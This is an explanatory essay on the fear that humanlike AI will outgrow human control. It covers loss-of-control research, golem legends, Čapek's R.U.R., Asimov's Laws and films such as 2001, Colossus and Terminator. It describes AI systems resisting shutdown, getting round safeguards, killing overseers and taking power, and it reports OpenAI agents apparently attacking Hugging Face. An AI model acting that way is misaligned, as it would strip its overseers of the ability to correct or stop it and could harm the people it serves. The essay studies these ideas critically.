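# The fear that humanlike AI will outgrow human control over the generations, in popular and religious writing

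## What exactly is feared?

Popular and religious writers who fear humanlike artificial intelligence (AI) expect that people will one day make an artificial being in their own likeness, that it will acquire a will of its own, and that later generations will be unable to control it. The idea is much older than computers. In Jewish legend, sacred words bring to life the golem, a figure made of earth. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a creature turns on his maker, and film audiences know the theme from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Preachers, church bodies and newspaper columnists now apply it to real machines.

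Writers usually deliver the warning as one story, which makes it easy to believe or dismiss whole. But the story makes four claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the rest:

- The machine gains self-determination, meaning that it chooses its own goals.
- It resembles us, in body, in mind or in both (likeness).
- Further machines succeed it, and it may help to build them (succession).
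- People born later cannot undo the result (irreversibility).

### Acting alone and choosing a goal

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion about robots. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig distinguishes the two uses in *Fully autonomous AI*. In robotics, an autonomous machine works without human guidance towards a goal that someone else has set. A self-driving car chooses its own speed and lane, but its makers gave it the purpose of getting from one place to another safely and efficiently. Philosophers, following Kant, use the word in a stronger sense, for an agent that gives itself its own law and so chooses its own goals. Totschnig calls this "full autonomy". "Self-determination" is a plainer name, and it leaves "autonomy" for the engineers' sense.

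Autonomy in that weaker sense comes in degrees. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI, describes a highly autonomous system as one that decides and acts on its own, and a system with low autonomy as one that pauses often for a person's approval. Neither description includes choosing a purpose. A firm that advertises an autonomous warehouse robot is promising that it will stop less often for approval.

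According to Totschnig, most of the literature on long-term AI risk holds that a machine could not rationally come to change its final goal. An agent judges every option by its final goal, including the option of replacing that goal, which nearly always scores badly. A machine built to cure malaria would cure less of it if it adopted the goal of playing chess, so a rational machine keeps the goal it has. Totschnig thinks this argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might come to change its final goal as it develops. He claims only that nobody can rule this out, not that anyone could build such a machine today.

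In the popular fear, the machine rebels because it no longer wants what its makers wanted, which assumes Totschnig is right that a machine could choose its own goals. The fear common among AI researchers doesn't require this assumption, because a machine that never chose a goal of its own could still resist shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because those things help with almost any goal. The field calls this instrumental convergence.

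### What it means to lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written largely for policymakers, defines it narrowly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. A chatbot that threatens its users has malfunctioned, but this is not loss of control in the report's sense.

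Three conditions would have to coincide, according to the same assessment. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The assessment defines the relevant capabilities, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so a machine without consciousness could meet all three conditions. The film version is quite different, because there the trouble starts when the machine becomes conscious.

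People can also lose control without a struggle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could also deliberately cause the loss by releasing highly agentic systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In its example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry despite a great harvest, because commanding his fields isn't enough to get him what he wants. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual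 task) could cause the loss.

Whether the loss lasts is a separate matter. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale, from earlier work by Stix and others, that rates loss of control by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A severe loss of control counts as "bounded" if people can end it and "strict" if it is also persistent. The claim that the loss would be irreversible concerns persistence, and it does not have to mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, all "locked-in indefinitely".

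### Bodies, software and two kinds of generation

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human body, and an android is a humanoid robot meant to pass for a person. An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools, usually without a body. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examined agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files. They carried out these sub-tasks alone but did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. They had a fair amount of autonomy but rather poor judgement, and showed no sign of self-determination.

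In late 2026 humanoid robots mostly load, carry and sort. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese workshop where they take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, against about 15 for a skilled worker, and Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that most humanoid robots are still in labs and showrooms. The most capable AI systems are software without bodies, as were the OpenAI agents that, according to OpenAI, probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. However, Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that OpenAI's Astra model, which was not designed for the physical world, can steer a robot arm well enough to teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge.

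"Generation" also has two meanings here. A human generation is the people born within a period of roughly 25 years. A machine generation is one version of a machine or model, which may help to build its successor. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, argues in the Hindustan Times article that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself. On either forecast, many machine generations could pass within one human generation.

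### How the claims come apart

Robots that are humanlike only in form are already on order. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports that the British company Humanoid plans to start installing its robots at two German sites of the industrial supplier Schaeffler in December 2026. The first phase at one of the sites will focus on handling boxes. The plan does not call for robots that choose their own goals or build their replacements, and Schaeffler can presumably stop using them if it is dissatisfied.

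Self-determination could occur alone if a program on a single computer, with no face or voice, began to set its own goals, and its operators noticed and switched it off, and nobody built another. Succession already occurs alone in industry, where machine tools make parts for the next model of machine tool while people draw up the plans. Gajewski's robots would be an example on a grander scale if people kept control of the designs and could still switch the robots off.

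Irreversibility without the other feared elements is harder to picture, though it may deserve the most attention. Suppose a country hands its administration to ordinary software with fixed goals and never replaces it. After fifty years, no official remembers how to do the work by hand, and the country cannot function without the system. People born there cannot undo the arrangement, even though no machine has rebelled or resembled a human.

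In practice, the claims support one another. If new versions of AI followed one another rapidly, people would have less time to understand each one before the next arrived, which would make a permanent loss of control more likely. Human likeness supports the other claims only psychologically. It makes self-determination easy to believe, because a thing shaped like a person seems bound to want what a person wants, but none of the definitions of loss of control above mentions a human form. Film-makers imagine AI in human terms, and Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's work, suspects that projecting human self-images onto future AI is a norm that governs the philosophical debate as well.

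### An android that asks how to improve itself

The historian Michael Bess gives an unusually complete version of the argument in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, which is online Appendix P to his book on human enhancement, *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*. The argument has five steps, which do not all rely on the same claim.

1. Scientists build the first robot with a human design, human-level intelligence and humanlike motivations. This step needs likeness, of mind more than of body.
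2. The android asks how it can extend its capabilities. Bess finds the question reasonable because people do the same through fitness programmes and advanced education. Likeness again carries the step. Self-determination is not yet necessary, since in Bess's telling the designers made the android regard self-optimisation as a worthwhile goal.
3. It finds several dozen things to upgrade, rebuilds them, and starts again with a better mind. The third round takes about half as long as the first. Within weeks nobody would recognise the robot, and it takes on new forms every few hours. This step needs succession, though here the machine generations all occur inside one machine.
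4. The resulting being gets round every safeguard that people have given it. For this Bess needs self-determination.
5. People find out whether such beings are kind, indifferent or harmful only after creating them, when it is too late to act. This step needs irreversibility, and from it Bess concludes that society should defer such machines indefinitely, until it is completely certain that they would do no harm.

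Much depends on the acceleration in the third step. If the rounds kept shrinking at the rate Bess gives, each would last about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and an endless series of them would fit into roughly three and a half times the length of the first. But Bess gives no reason why improvements should keep coming faster instead of running out. His own comparison to a fitness programme suggests the opposite, because people who take one up usually make their quickest gains early.

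The android also becomes less like a human as it improves itself. By the third step its body has changed, and Bess illustrates the danger with a few million "robot bushes", a design by the roboticist Hans Moravec that looks nothing like a person. Bess thinks people could not predict how such beings would treat them because their minds would be so foreign. The android therefore needs a human mind to begin improving itself, but becomes frightening once it no longer has one.

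The fourth step matters most. Bess considers shutdown programs, built-in morality and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. He rejects them all, arguing that a machine without genuine autonomy stays controllable but is of limited use, while one with genuine autonomy will find a way to revise its moral code and bypass the failsafes. This argument seems too hasty, because it uses "autonomy" in both senses at once. A machine could be very capable of acting alone and still have a fixed goal. On the view that Totschnig opposes, such a machine would have reason to protect its final goal, so if its makers had managed to put a sound moral code there, greater intelligence would make the code safer. It is far from certain that they could manage this, and a machine with a badly chosen goal would protect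 that too. Bess could also side with Totschnig, but then he would need to show that a clever machine will change its goals, whereas Totschnig claims only that it might.

Uuk and colleagues summarise a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that runs from literal obedience to full delegation. Systems that interpret orders with common sense and systems that model what people intend fall in between. Yampolskiy agrees with Bess that giving a machine more freedom leaves its makers with less control, but he treats this as a matter of degree.

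Bess mostly asserts the last step. His conclusion depends heavily on it, because a mistake that people could reverse would justify careful trials, not an indefinite ban. The appendix also lacks the later generations that appear in the popular warning. The whole transformation takes weeks, and the people it leaves behind are the designers themselves.

### Who voices the fear, and to whom

Bess writes for general readers, as do the novelists and screenwriters from whom most people know the story. These fiction writers need a rebel with motives, so they favour self-determination and likeness over the duller possibility of gradual dependence. Their audiences also choose to be frightened and know that the events are invented.

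Preachers and church bodies address people who believe that God made human beings in his image. For that audience, a humanlike machine raises questions about worship and human worth as well as safety. *The Robots Are Coming*, a Western Journal column for American Christians, dismisses the idea of a robot rebellion because today's robots have "no ambitions, spiritual awareness, or thirst for power". It warns instead of idolatry, in which people surrender moral authority to a machine that speaks well and seems wise. In secular terms this is close to passive loss of control, since people give up authority because the machine seems humanlike, without it having any self-determination.

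Some of the alarm comes from people who build the technology. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis introduces himself as a professional "brain building" researcher who considers artificial brains a magnificent goal but is terrified of what may follow if the work succeeds too well. He is writing for the public, and his profession gives him some of his authority. Researchers writing for governments take a different tone, and their readers want to know how likely such an outcome is and how it would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no consensus on likelihood. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

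## What did religious legends say about artificial beings?

Jews told stories about artificial people for more than a thousand years before the first known written account of a dangerous one, and that one was dangerous mainly because of its size. The golem of Prague is one of the youngest versions of the legend, though writers usually start with it when they want to show that the fear is old.

### A man who could not answer

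The oldest account is a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and lore from around the sixth century. The rabbi Rava claims that righteous people could create a world if they wished, since only their sins separate them from God. He then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a fellow rabbi made him and orders him back to dust. The next lines, as translated in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), describe two rabbis who studied a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, obtained a calf that way and ate it.

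The man in this story harms nobody. His only fault is that he can't speak, and Zeira stops him with a single sentence. Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, thinks the passage makes creating an artificial man entirely permissible, because if only sin prevents the righteous from creating, then God would like them to be sinless and create. Speech mattered because people took it as the mark of a mind. A prayer book of 1560, excerpted on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, says that a person may know how to make a new creature but only God can give it speech.

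The Aramaic text of the Talmud calls Rava's creature only "a man". Sefaria's *Robot*, a topic page whose title shows how modern readers take the story, adds "a golem" in translation. The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139. According to Ambrus, the two leading scholars of the subject disagree about its meaning there: Gershom Scholem took it to mean something unformed, while Moshe Idel argues that it may mean an embryo that already has a form. In both readings, it refers to an incomplete human being.

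### A ritual with no servant in it

Scholem, the main author of the encyclopaedia entry reprinted as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, traces the fixed use of "golem" for an artificial man to Jewish pietists in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Germany. They treated the *Book of Creation* as a manual for making one. Several men shaped a figure from virgin soil, then walked around it as if dancing while they recited combinations of Hebrew letters and the secret name of God. The figure rose, and when they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse, it sank back.

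No early source mentions any practical use for the golem. Scholem considered its creation an ecstatic experience with a symbolic meaning, and the Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* quotes his remark that the golem "no sooner created, is dissolved again into dust". Ambrus reports that Idel rejects the emphasis on ecstasy and thinks the mystics wanted to know God by doing what God had done. In an addition to Scholem's entry, Idel points out that Arabic books of magic described very similar figures before the German pietists did, so the practice may be older than Scholem's account suggests. Neither scholar thinks these mystics were trying to make a worker.

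An early thirteenth-century text that Ambrus summarises does show some unease. In it, a golem that can speak warns its makers that they risk replacing God as supreme creator, and suggests that they destroy it. The text applies to God both the Hebrew word *emet* (truth) and *met* (dead), which is *emet* without its first letter. The golem plainly has a mind, and the danger it describes is idolatry. The Western Journal column also warns that talking machines could lead to idolatry.

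### The golem that grew

German Jews were telling stories about golems that did chores by the fifteenth century, according to Scholem, and in the seventeenth a Jewish scholar wrote that everyone told them. The first dangerous golem appears in legends about Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583.

In the earliest surviving version of Elijah's story, the golem works hard for the rabbi for a long time and threatens nobody. Ambrus, following Idel, cites this version from a manuscript that an anonymous Polish Kabbalist wrote between 1630 and 1660. The danger appears in a letter by the Christian scholar Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), a post about the letter on the blog On the Main Line, notes that this was less than a century after Elijah's lifetime.

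Arnold describes a golem, a household servant with *emet* on its forehead that understands orders but cannot speak and may not leave the house. It starts out very small but grows every day until it is bigger than everyone in the house. The family must then quickly erase the first letter so that the golem collapses into clay. Rabbi Elijah waited too long and could no longer reach the forehead. He managed to stop his golem only because it still obeyed him. He told it to take off his boots, and when it bent down he erased the letter. The clay fell on him and crushed him to death.

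Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi descended from Elijah, gives a milder ending in his autobiography. He had heard from his father, Zevi Hirsch Ashkenazi, that Elijah saw the golem growing and feared it would destroy the universe. The golem scarred Elijah's face as he pulled the holy name from its forehead, and then it fell to dust. Arnold was an outsider reporting secondhand what Polish Jews said, but a similar tradition in Elijah's own family makes it unlikely that Arnold or his informants made up the danger.

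Ambrus doubts that the golem became dangerous because it had acquired a consciousness of its own, since it obeys perfectly, or as a punishment for pride, since the makers in these stories are very pious men. He proposes that work sharpened a tension in the figure, which now did human jobs but was still mute and less than human. A simpler explanation may be that the golem now lasted longer. The mystics dissolved theirs almost at once, but a servant is useful only if it stays in the house, which gives a slowly developing fault time to become serious.

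Ashkenazi and Emden also both ruled that a golem could not count towards the quorum that Jewish communal prayer requires. Ashkenazi argued from the Talmud that Rava's man cannot have been human, because otherwise Zeira would have committed murder. In the late nineteenth century Rabbi Gershon Hanokh Leiner objected that a maker without sin could have produced a complete human being, and that Adam was fully human although no mother bore him. The rabbis were arguing about what people might owe to an artificial man, not whether he might rebel.

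### How the story reached Prague

Judah Loew, a famous rabbi of Prague, died in 1609. Scholem found no basis for the golem legend in Loew's life or in the period close to it, and thought that storytellers transferred it to him from Elijah, apparently in the second half of the eighteenth century. Ambrus dates the transfer to the first third of the nineteenth. The Jewish Museum Berlin says nobody knows why Loew was chosen. By then the legend had readers outside Judaism, and the New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* notes that one of the Grimm brothers published a popular version, more dramatic than most older ones.

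In the Prague legend, Rabbi Loew's golem works all week, and every Friday evening Loew removes the divine name so that the golem can rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild and destroys things until Loew manages to deactivate it, after which he never uses it again. The early versions disagree about how much it destroys. Many people now know the golem as the protector of Prague's Jews against the accusation that they murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Scholem called the link between the golem and this accusation entirely modern. The link spread through a 1909 book that its author, Judah Rosenberg, passed off as an old manuscript.

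### Talos, the talking figure and Babel

Talos, the bronze guardian of Crete in Greek myth, is older than any golem. In the usual account, the god Hephaestus made him, and he runs around the island three times a day and throws rocks at approaching ships. A single vein runs through his body and is sealed at the ankle. In Apollonius of Rhodes' epic *Argonautica*, from the third century BC, the sorceress Medea bewitches him from the deck of the *Argo*, and he grazes his ankle on a rock and bleeds to death. In another ancient version, she promises to make him immortal, then pulls out the nail that seals the vein. Talos does his job until an enemy finds his weak point. The second version gives him a wish of his own, to become immortal, but Medea exploits it and it poses no threat to his owners.

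In a Christian legend, Albertus Magnus, the thirteenth-century philosopher who taught Thomas Aquinas, built a figure, or in some versions only a head, that could talk and answer questions. Aquinas smashed it. Some storytellers say he took it for the devil's work, and others say its chatter disturbed his studies. The first explanation would have come naturally to readers who knew the speaking image of the beast in the Book of Revelation. The story appears in writing only after both men were dead. The figure never disobeys its maker, and Aquinas, who destroys it, objects to its existing at all.

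Preachers who talk about AI often also cite the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start to build a city and a tower that will reach heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language so that they cannot understand one another, and scatters them across the earth. The story can serve as a warning about ambition, but it is not about whether an artificial being would obey, since nobody in it makes one.

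### Are these warnings of revolt?

None of the stories above clearly contains a revolt, if revolt means that the creature refuses an order because it wants something else. Even so, people often describe these legends as ancient warnings that our creations will rise against us.

The Prague legend comes closest to a revolt, but its golem pursues no purpose against Loew and runs wild because he fails to switch it off. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the golem in "a fit of rage", which suggests a grievance. Ambrus, however, writes that its malfunction is "nothing like the monster's revolt" in *Frankenstein*. Emden's version may be stronger evidence, because that golem injures Elijah as he removes the name. This could be read as resistance to shutdown, which would not require self-determination, but Emden does not say that the golem meant to injure him, and falling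 clay could also have scarred his face.

The Chelm story shows one way that uncontrolled growth can lead to a loss of control, in which the off switch still works but the owner can no longer reach it. The stories of Rava's man and the medieval ritual treat making a person as a pious act, or at least an impressive one. That attitude lasted into the eighteenth century, when the scholar Elijah of Vilna told a pupil that he had begun to make a golem as a boy and stopped only because he saw a vision.

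Neither the Chelm disaster nor the early Prague one depends on a golem literally obeying a badly worded order. The servant that does exactly what it was told, and floods the house, comes from Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, though some modern retellings give the golem a similar episode. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* presents a golem without common sense as an example of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The article also asks whether we could switch our machines off in time, as Loew did, and that question fits the old stories well.

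The legends also lack two of the four claims in the modern fear. No golem makes another, and every golem ends as dust or clay, usually destroyed by its maker, so the problem does not pass to later generations.

The rebels in Jewish and Christian tradition, such as Adam, Eve and Satan, were created by God rather than by people. Ambrus observes that the idea of a created being who takes its independence and then threatens its creator fits one possible reading of the Christian story. The rebel in the popular fear of AI probably comes from this tradition, with humans in God's place.

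### The golem in the computer room

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) calls the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem, though Ambrus notes that the golem appears in the text only twice. Wiener accepted the late legend without question and wrote that Loew had convinced the Emperor Rudolf of his powers. He was more interested in the religious problem of a creator who plays a game against his own creature, as God does with the devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. The contest is meaningless if God is all-powerful, so Wiener asked whether a limited creator could play a significant game against something he had made. He thought engineers had put themselves in that position, since a program at IBM already played checkers and appeared to improve with experience.

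Wiener also described how machines, which he compared to the golem, could reproduce. One machine could copy another whose inner workings are unknown. Engineers feed the same random electrical signal into the unknown machine and a set of known components, multiply the outputs together and average the results over time. The averages show how much of each component is needed to imitate the unknown machine, and the apparatus can apply these settings itself. The copy behaves like the original without looking like it. Since copying is never exact, and a copy can serve as the next original, Wiener concluded that small variations could be inherited, as in Darwinian evolution. He did not predict that such machines would escape control, but he described successive generations of artificial beings, which the legends had not.

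Wiener warned mainly that machines would obey too literally. He called magic in stories "singularly literal-minded" and expected the same of automatic machines that learn. His best example is W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if this exterminated its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of winning. Wiener wanted a person to be able to check the intermediate results and turn back, and said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He thought failsafe devices were useful against known dangers but of little value against dangers nobody had recognised.

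None of this requires a machine to choose its own goals, and it is much closer to what AI researchers now fear than to the popular story. Wiener also gave an early description of passive loss of control. He worried about people he called gadget worshippers, who want subordinates that never talk back and would like to leave dangerous decisions to a device so that nobody can blame them.

Scholem took up the comparison a year later, in a lighter tone. The Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, had built a new computer, and he suggested to its designer, Chaim Pekeris, naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name. The machine cost $800,000 and could plot ocean tides, according to *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. Pekeris was already planning a "Super Golem" to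 forecast the next day's weather.

According to the National Library of Israel, Scholem said at the dedication on 17 June 1965 that the old golem ran on the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet and the new one on just two digits, and that the Kabbalists would have welcomed the simplification. He admitted that the computer did not look like a man, and noted that the golem had grown, whereas computers would probably shrink. He ended with a request to the golem and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

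Charlotte Klein, reviewing *The Messianic Idea in Judaism and Other Essays on Jewish Spirituality*, the book in which Scholem reprinted the address, drew the lesson that both the golem and the computer can only carry out their masters' will. This fits the legends, but she left out a difference Scholem had pointed out. He doubted that the golem of Prague could have corrected its mistakes, while the computer in Rehovot seemed able, in some ways, "to learn and to improve himself".

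## How did fiction turn the artificial servant into a rebel?

In the legends, the golem works until something goes wrong. Modern writers added a servant that no longer wants to serve. Their plot usually has four steps: people make servants for work, the servants become able to refuse, they discover a grievance or a goal, and they take power. The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, finished in 1920, includes all four steps and introduced the word "robot".

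### A word for forced labour

Čapek credited the word "robot" to his brother Josef, a painter. In his account, which the online literary journal Blackbird (2022) prints in English, he had an idea for a play about artificial workers but did not know what to call them, and "Laboři" seemed too literal. Josef, who was painting with a second brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them "Roboti" and went on painting. Glagoslav's *who invented the word robot* traces the story to a 1933 newspaper column, published more than a decade after the event. The brush may therefore be an embellishment, but Čapek had no obvious reason to credit his brother falsely.

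*Robota* is Czech for forced labour, the kind that serfs owed their lords. English readers missed this because the synopsis printed with the first English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) translates "robot" simply as "worker".

Čapek's robots are made of an artificial living paste, not metal. The factory mixes the paste in kneading troughs, prepares livers and brains in vats, and weaves nerves in a spinning mill. Today the robots would be called androids. Helena Glory, who visits the factory on behalf of a league for the protection of robots, mistakes a robot secretary for a woman and then the human managers for robots.

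### How Čapek's robots come to refuse

Old Rossum, who discovered the paste, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary by making a complete human being. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted cheap labour. He reasoned that abilities such as playing the piano are no help in weaving or counting, so he left out everything that did not contribute to work. When Helena arrives, a robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects that goods will soon be almost free and that nobody will have to work.

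These robots have no reason to refuse anything. Domin offers to have his secretary cut open to prove that she is a robot, and she does not object. Occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the robot to the stamping mill as defective, but Helena suspects it is a sort of revolt.

The company's own improvements then make the robots able to refuse. Dr Gall, the head of research, works on pain nerves because robots keep damaging themselves in the machinery without noticing. Later, at Helena's request, he secretly makes a few hundred robots more like people. She hopes they will understand humans better and so be unable to hate them. When Domin finds out, he answers that "nobody can hate man more than man."

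Radius, one of the altered robots, works in the library and has read a great deal. He tells Helena that he doesn't want a master, and a moment later that he wants to be "master over people". He complains that humans are weaker and less skilful than robots and only give orders.

By the time the robots take power, people have already given them most of it. When American workers smashed the robots that had taken their jobs, people armed the robots against the workers, and governments then bought robots as soldiers. Robots now outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one. Women have stopped having children, and Gall half suspects that nature has taken offence. The universities ask for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want bigger armies. Nobody dares to demand a halt, because robots are so convenient. This passive loss of control comes years before the active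 kind, when the rebels only have to seize railways, ships and weapons that robots presumably already operate.

The managers in Čapek's play disagree about what caused the robots' revolt. Gall blames the alterations he made to some of them. Busman, who runs the business side, points out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of robots, which he says were built to meet demand. Čapek does not decide between them, and both could be right, since a few hundred leaders would have achieved little without hundreds of millions of followers. Later film-makers mostly preferred Gall's explanation, in which something changes inside the machine, to Busman's, which doesn't require the machines to have souls.

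### The burnt formula

The managers' one remaining hold over the robots is old Rossum's manuscript. Robots are sterile and last about twenty years at best, and nobody can make more without it. Domin had meant to sail away with it and dictate terms. With the house surrounded, the managers agree to trade it for their lives, and Busman suggests shelling the factory once they are at sea. But Helena burned both copies that morning, because she wanted to close the factory and was horrified that no more children were being born. The robots kill everyone on the island except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. A year later they can find no other human on earth.

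Victory changes little about how the robots live. Their manifesto orders them to kill all mankind and then go back to work, and they do. Nine million spindles run day and night, and there is no room left for what they produce. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, Radius says they thought it was for future generations. But eight million robots have died within the year, and the machines meant to make new ones turn out only shapeless lumps, so there will be no future generations. Humans have permanently lost control of the robots, but the robots' self-determination is incomplete because they have found nothing to do except the work their masters gave them.

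Čapek ends the play with two robots, Primus and a second Helena. Gall had thought this Helena a failure because she was lovely but no good for work. Alquist tests the pair by threatening to dissect one of them, and each offers to die in the other's place. He lets them go and calls them Adam and Eve. The dialogue doesn't make clear whether they can have children, though the 1922 New York production showed Helena holding a robot baby. If they can, artificial people will inherit the earth, but only by becoming very like the people they replaced.

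English-speaking audiences got a milder version of this, because the translator, Paul Selver, merged two robot characters into one and considerably toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University's web page *RUR*. Čapek thought that critics paid too much attention to the robots. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*). The third act reflects that interest, since the managers spend most of it arguing about who is to blame while the robots stand silently outside.

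### Asimov writes the rebellion out

Isaac Asimov disliked this kind of plot. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex", and in his stories it makes robots hard to sell even though they are quite safe. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) explain in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that he introduced the Three Laws of Robotics to get away from the pattern. He set them out in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing, the Second requires obedience, and the Third requires self-preservation. The order is essential, because a robot that put the Third Law first would kill to avoid being switched off.

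Asimov did not assume that the Laws would work smoothly. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, which weakens the Second Law, requiring him to obey. Because he was expensive, his builders have also strengthened the Third Law, which requires him to protect himself. The danger rises as he nears the pool, until the two Laws balance and he circles the pool at that distance. One of the engineers frees him by walking into the deadly heat, so that the First Law, which requires him to protect humans, overrides the other two.

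Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls Asimov's Laws of Robotics "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report refers to them. That seems fair, given that Asimov built many of his plots on ways the Laws could go wrong. Barthelmess and Furbach argue that by inventing the Laws, Asimov conceded the point he wanted to dispute, because makers need such protection only if robots are dangerous to begin with. But a machine can need safeguards without being liable to rebel, as a circular saw does, and Asimov thought of robots in much the same way.

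Asimov himself found the most serious gap in his Laws of Robotics, in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). A company wants to sell robots on Earth, where people fear them. A robot there would take orders from all sorts of people, including children, fools and criminals, so it must be able to judge whose orders deserve obedience. The company builds two robots, George Nine and George Ten, which learn to judge people by mind, character and knowledge, and to ignore superficial things such as appearance. The Georges also suggest that the company get people used to robots by introducing small robot animals so simple that they need no Laws.

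The company then puts the Georges into storage, where they ask each other which human being is the fittest to be obeyed, and each names the other. They reason that if appearance doesn't matter, neither does being made of metal. They conclude that they are the human beings whom the Laws protect, and that they rank above ordinary humans. They wait until there are more robots like them.

The Georges keep the goal they were given but change their minds about whom it covers, as their makers trained them to do. They never break a Law, and they bear no grudge. Beth Singler, who also appears in the Cambridge article, expects that a superior AI would break laws as people do. Asimov's story is more worrying, because a maker who watched only for disobedience would notice nothing wrong.

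### Four machines and their motives

Film-makers have given the rebellious machine several quite different reasons to rebel.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has conflicting orders. The film leaves his breakdown largely unexplained, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel HAL must report accurately to the crew while hiding the purpose of the voyage from them. He begins to make mistakes, and the astronauts discuss disconnecting him. HAL concludes that this would endanger the mission and kills all but one of them. He remains committed to the mission his makers gave him, and the survivor can still switch him off by hand.

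In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles until they get it back. Colossus then takes over the world, promising an end to war and famine, and orders people to build a larger machine. It too is carrying out its instructions. Nobody can turn it off because its designers made it impregnable to keep enemies out. Jack Williamson had told a gentler version in "With Folded Hands" (1947), where robots built to serve people and guard them from harm forbid anything risky, until people are allowed to do almost nothing. Asimov eventually added a law to protect humanity as a whole, which would give a robot some of the same excuses.

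In the *Terminator* films, Skynet turns on humans to defend itself. According to *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military puts it in charge of strategic defence, it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian reply will destroy its enemies at home. The shutdown attempt explains the rebellion better than the self-awareness that audiences tend to remember, since instrumental convergence could lead even a machine without any inner life to resist. Skynet itself has no body, and the humanoid robots are its weapons. The loss of control isn't permanent. In the first film, the humans have won the war by 2029, so Skynet sends a Terminator back in time.

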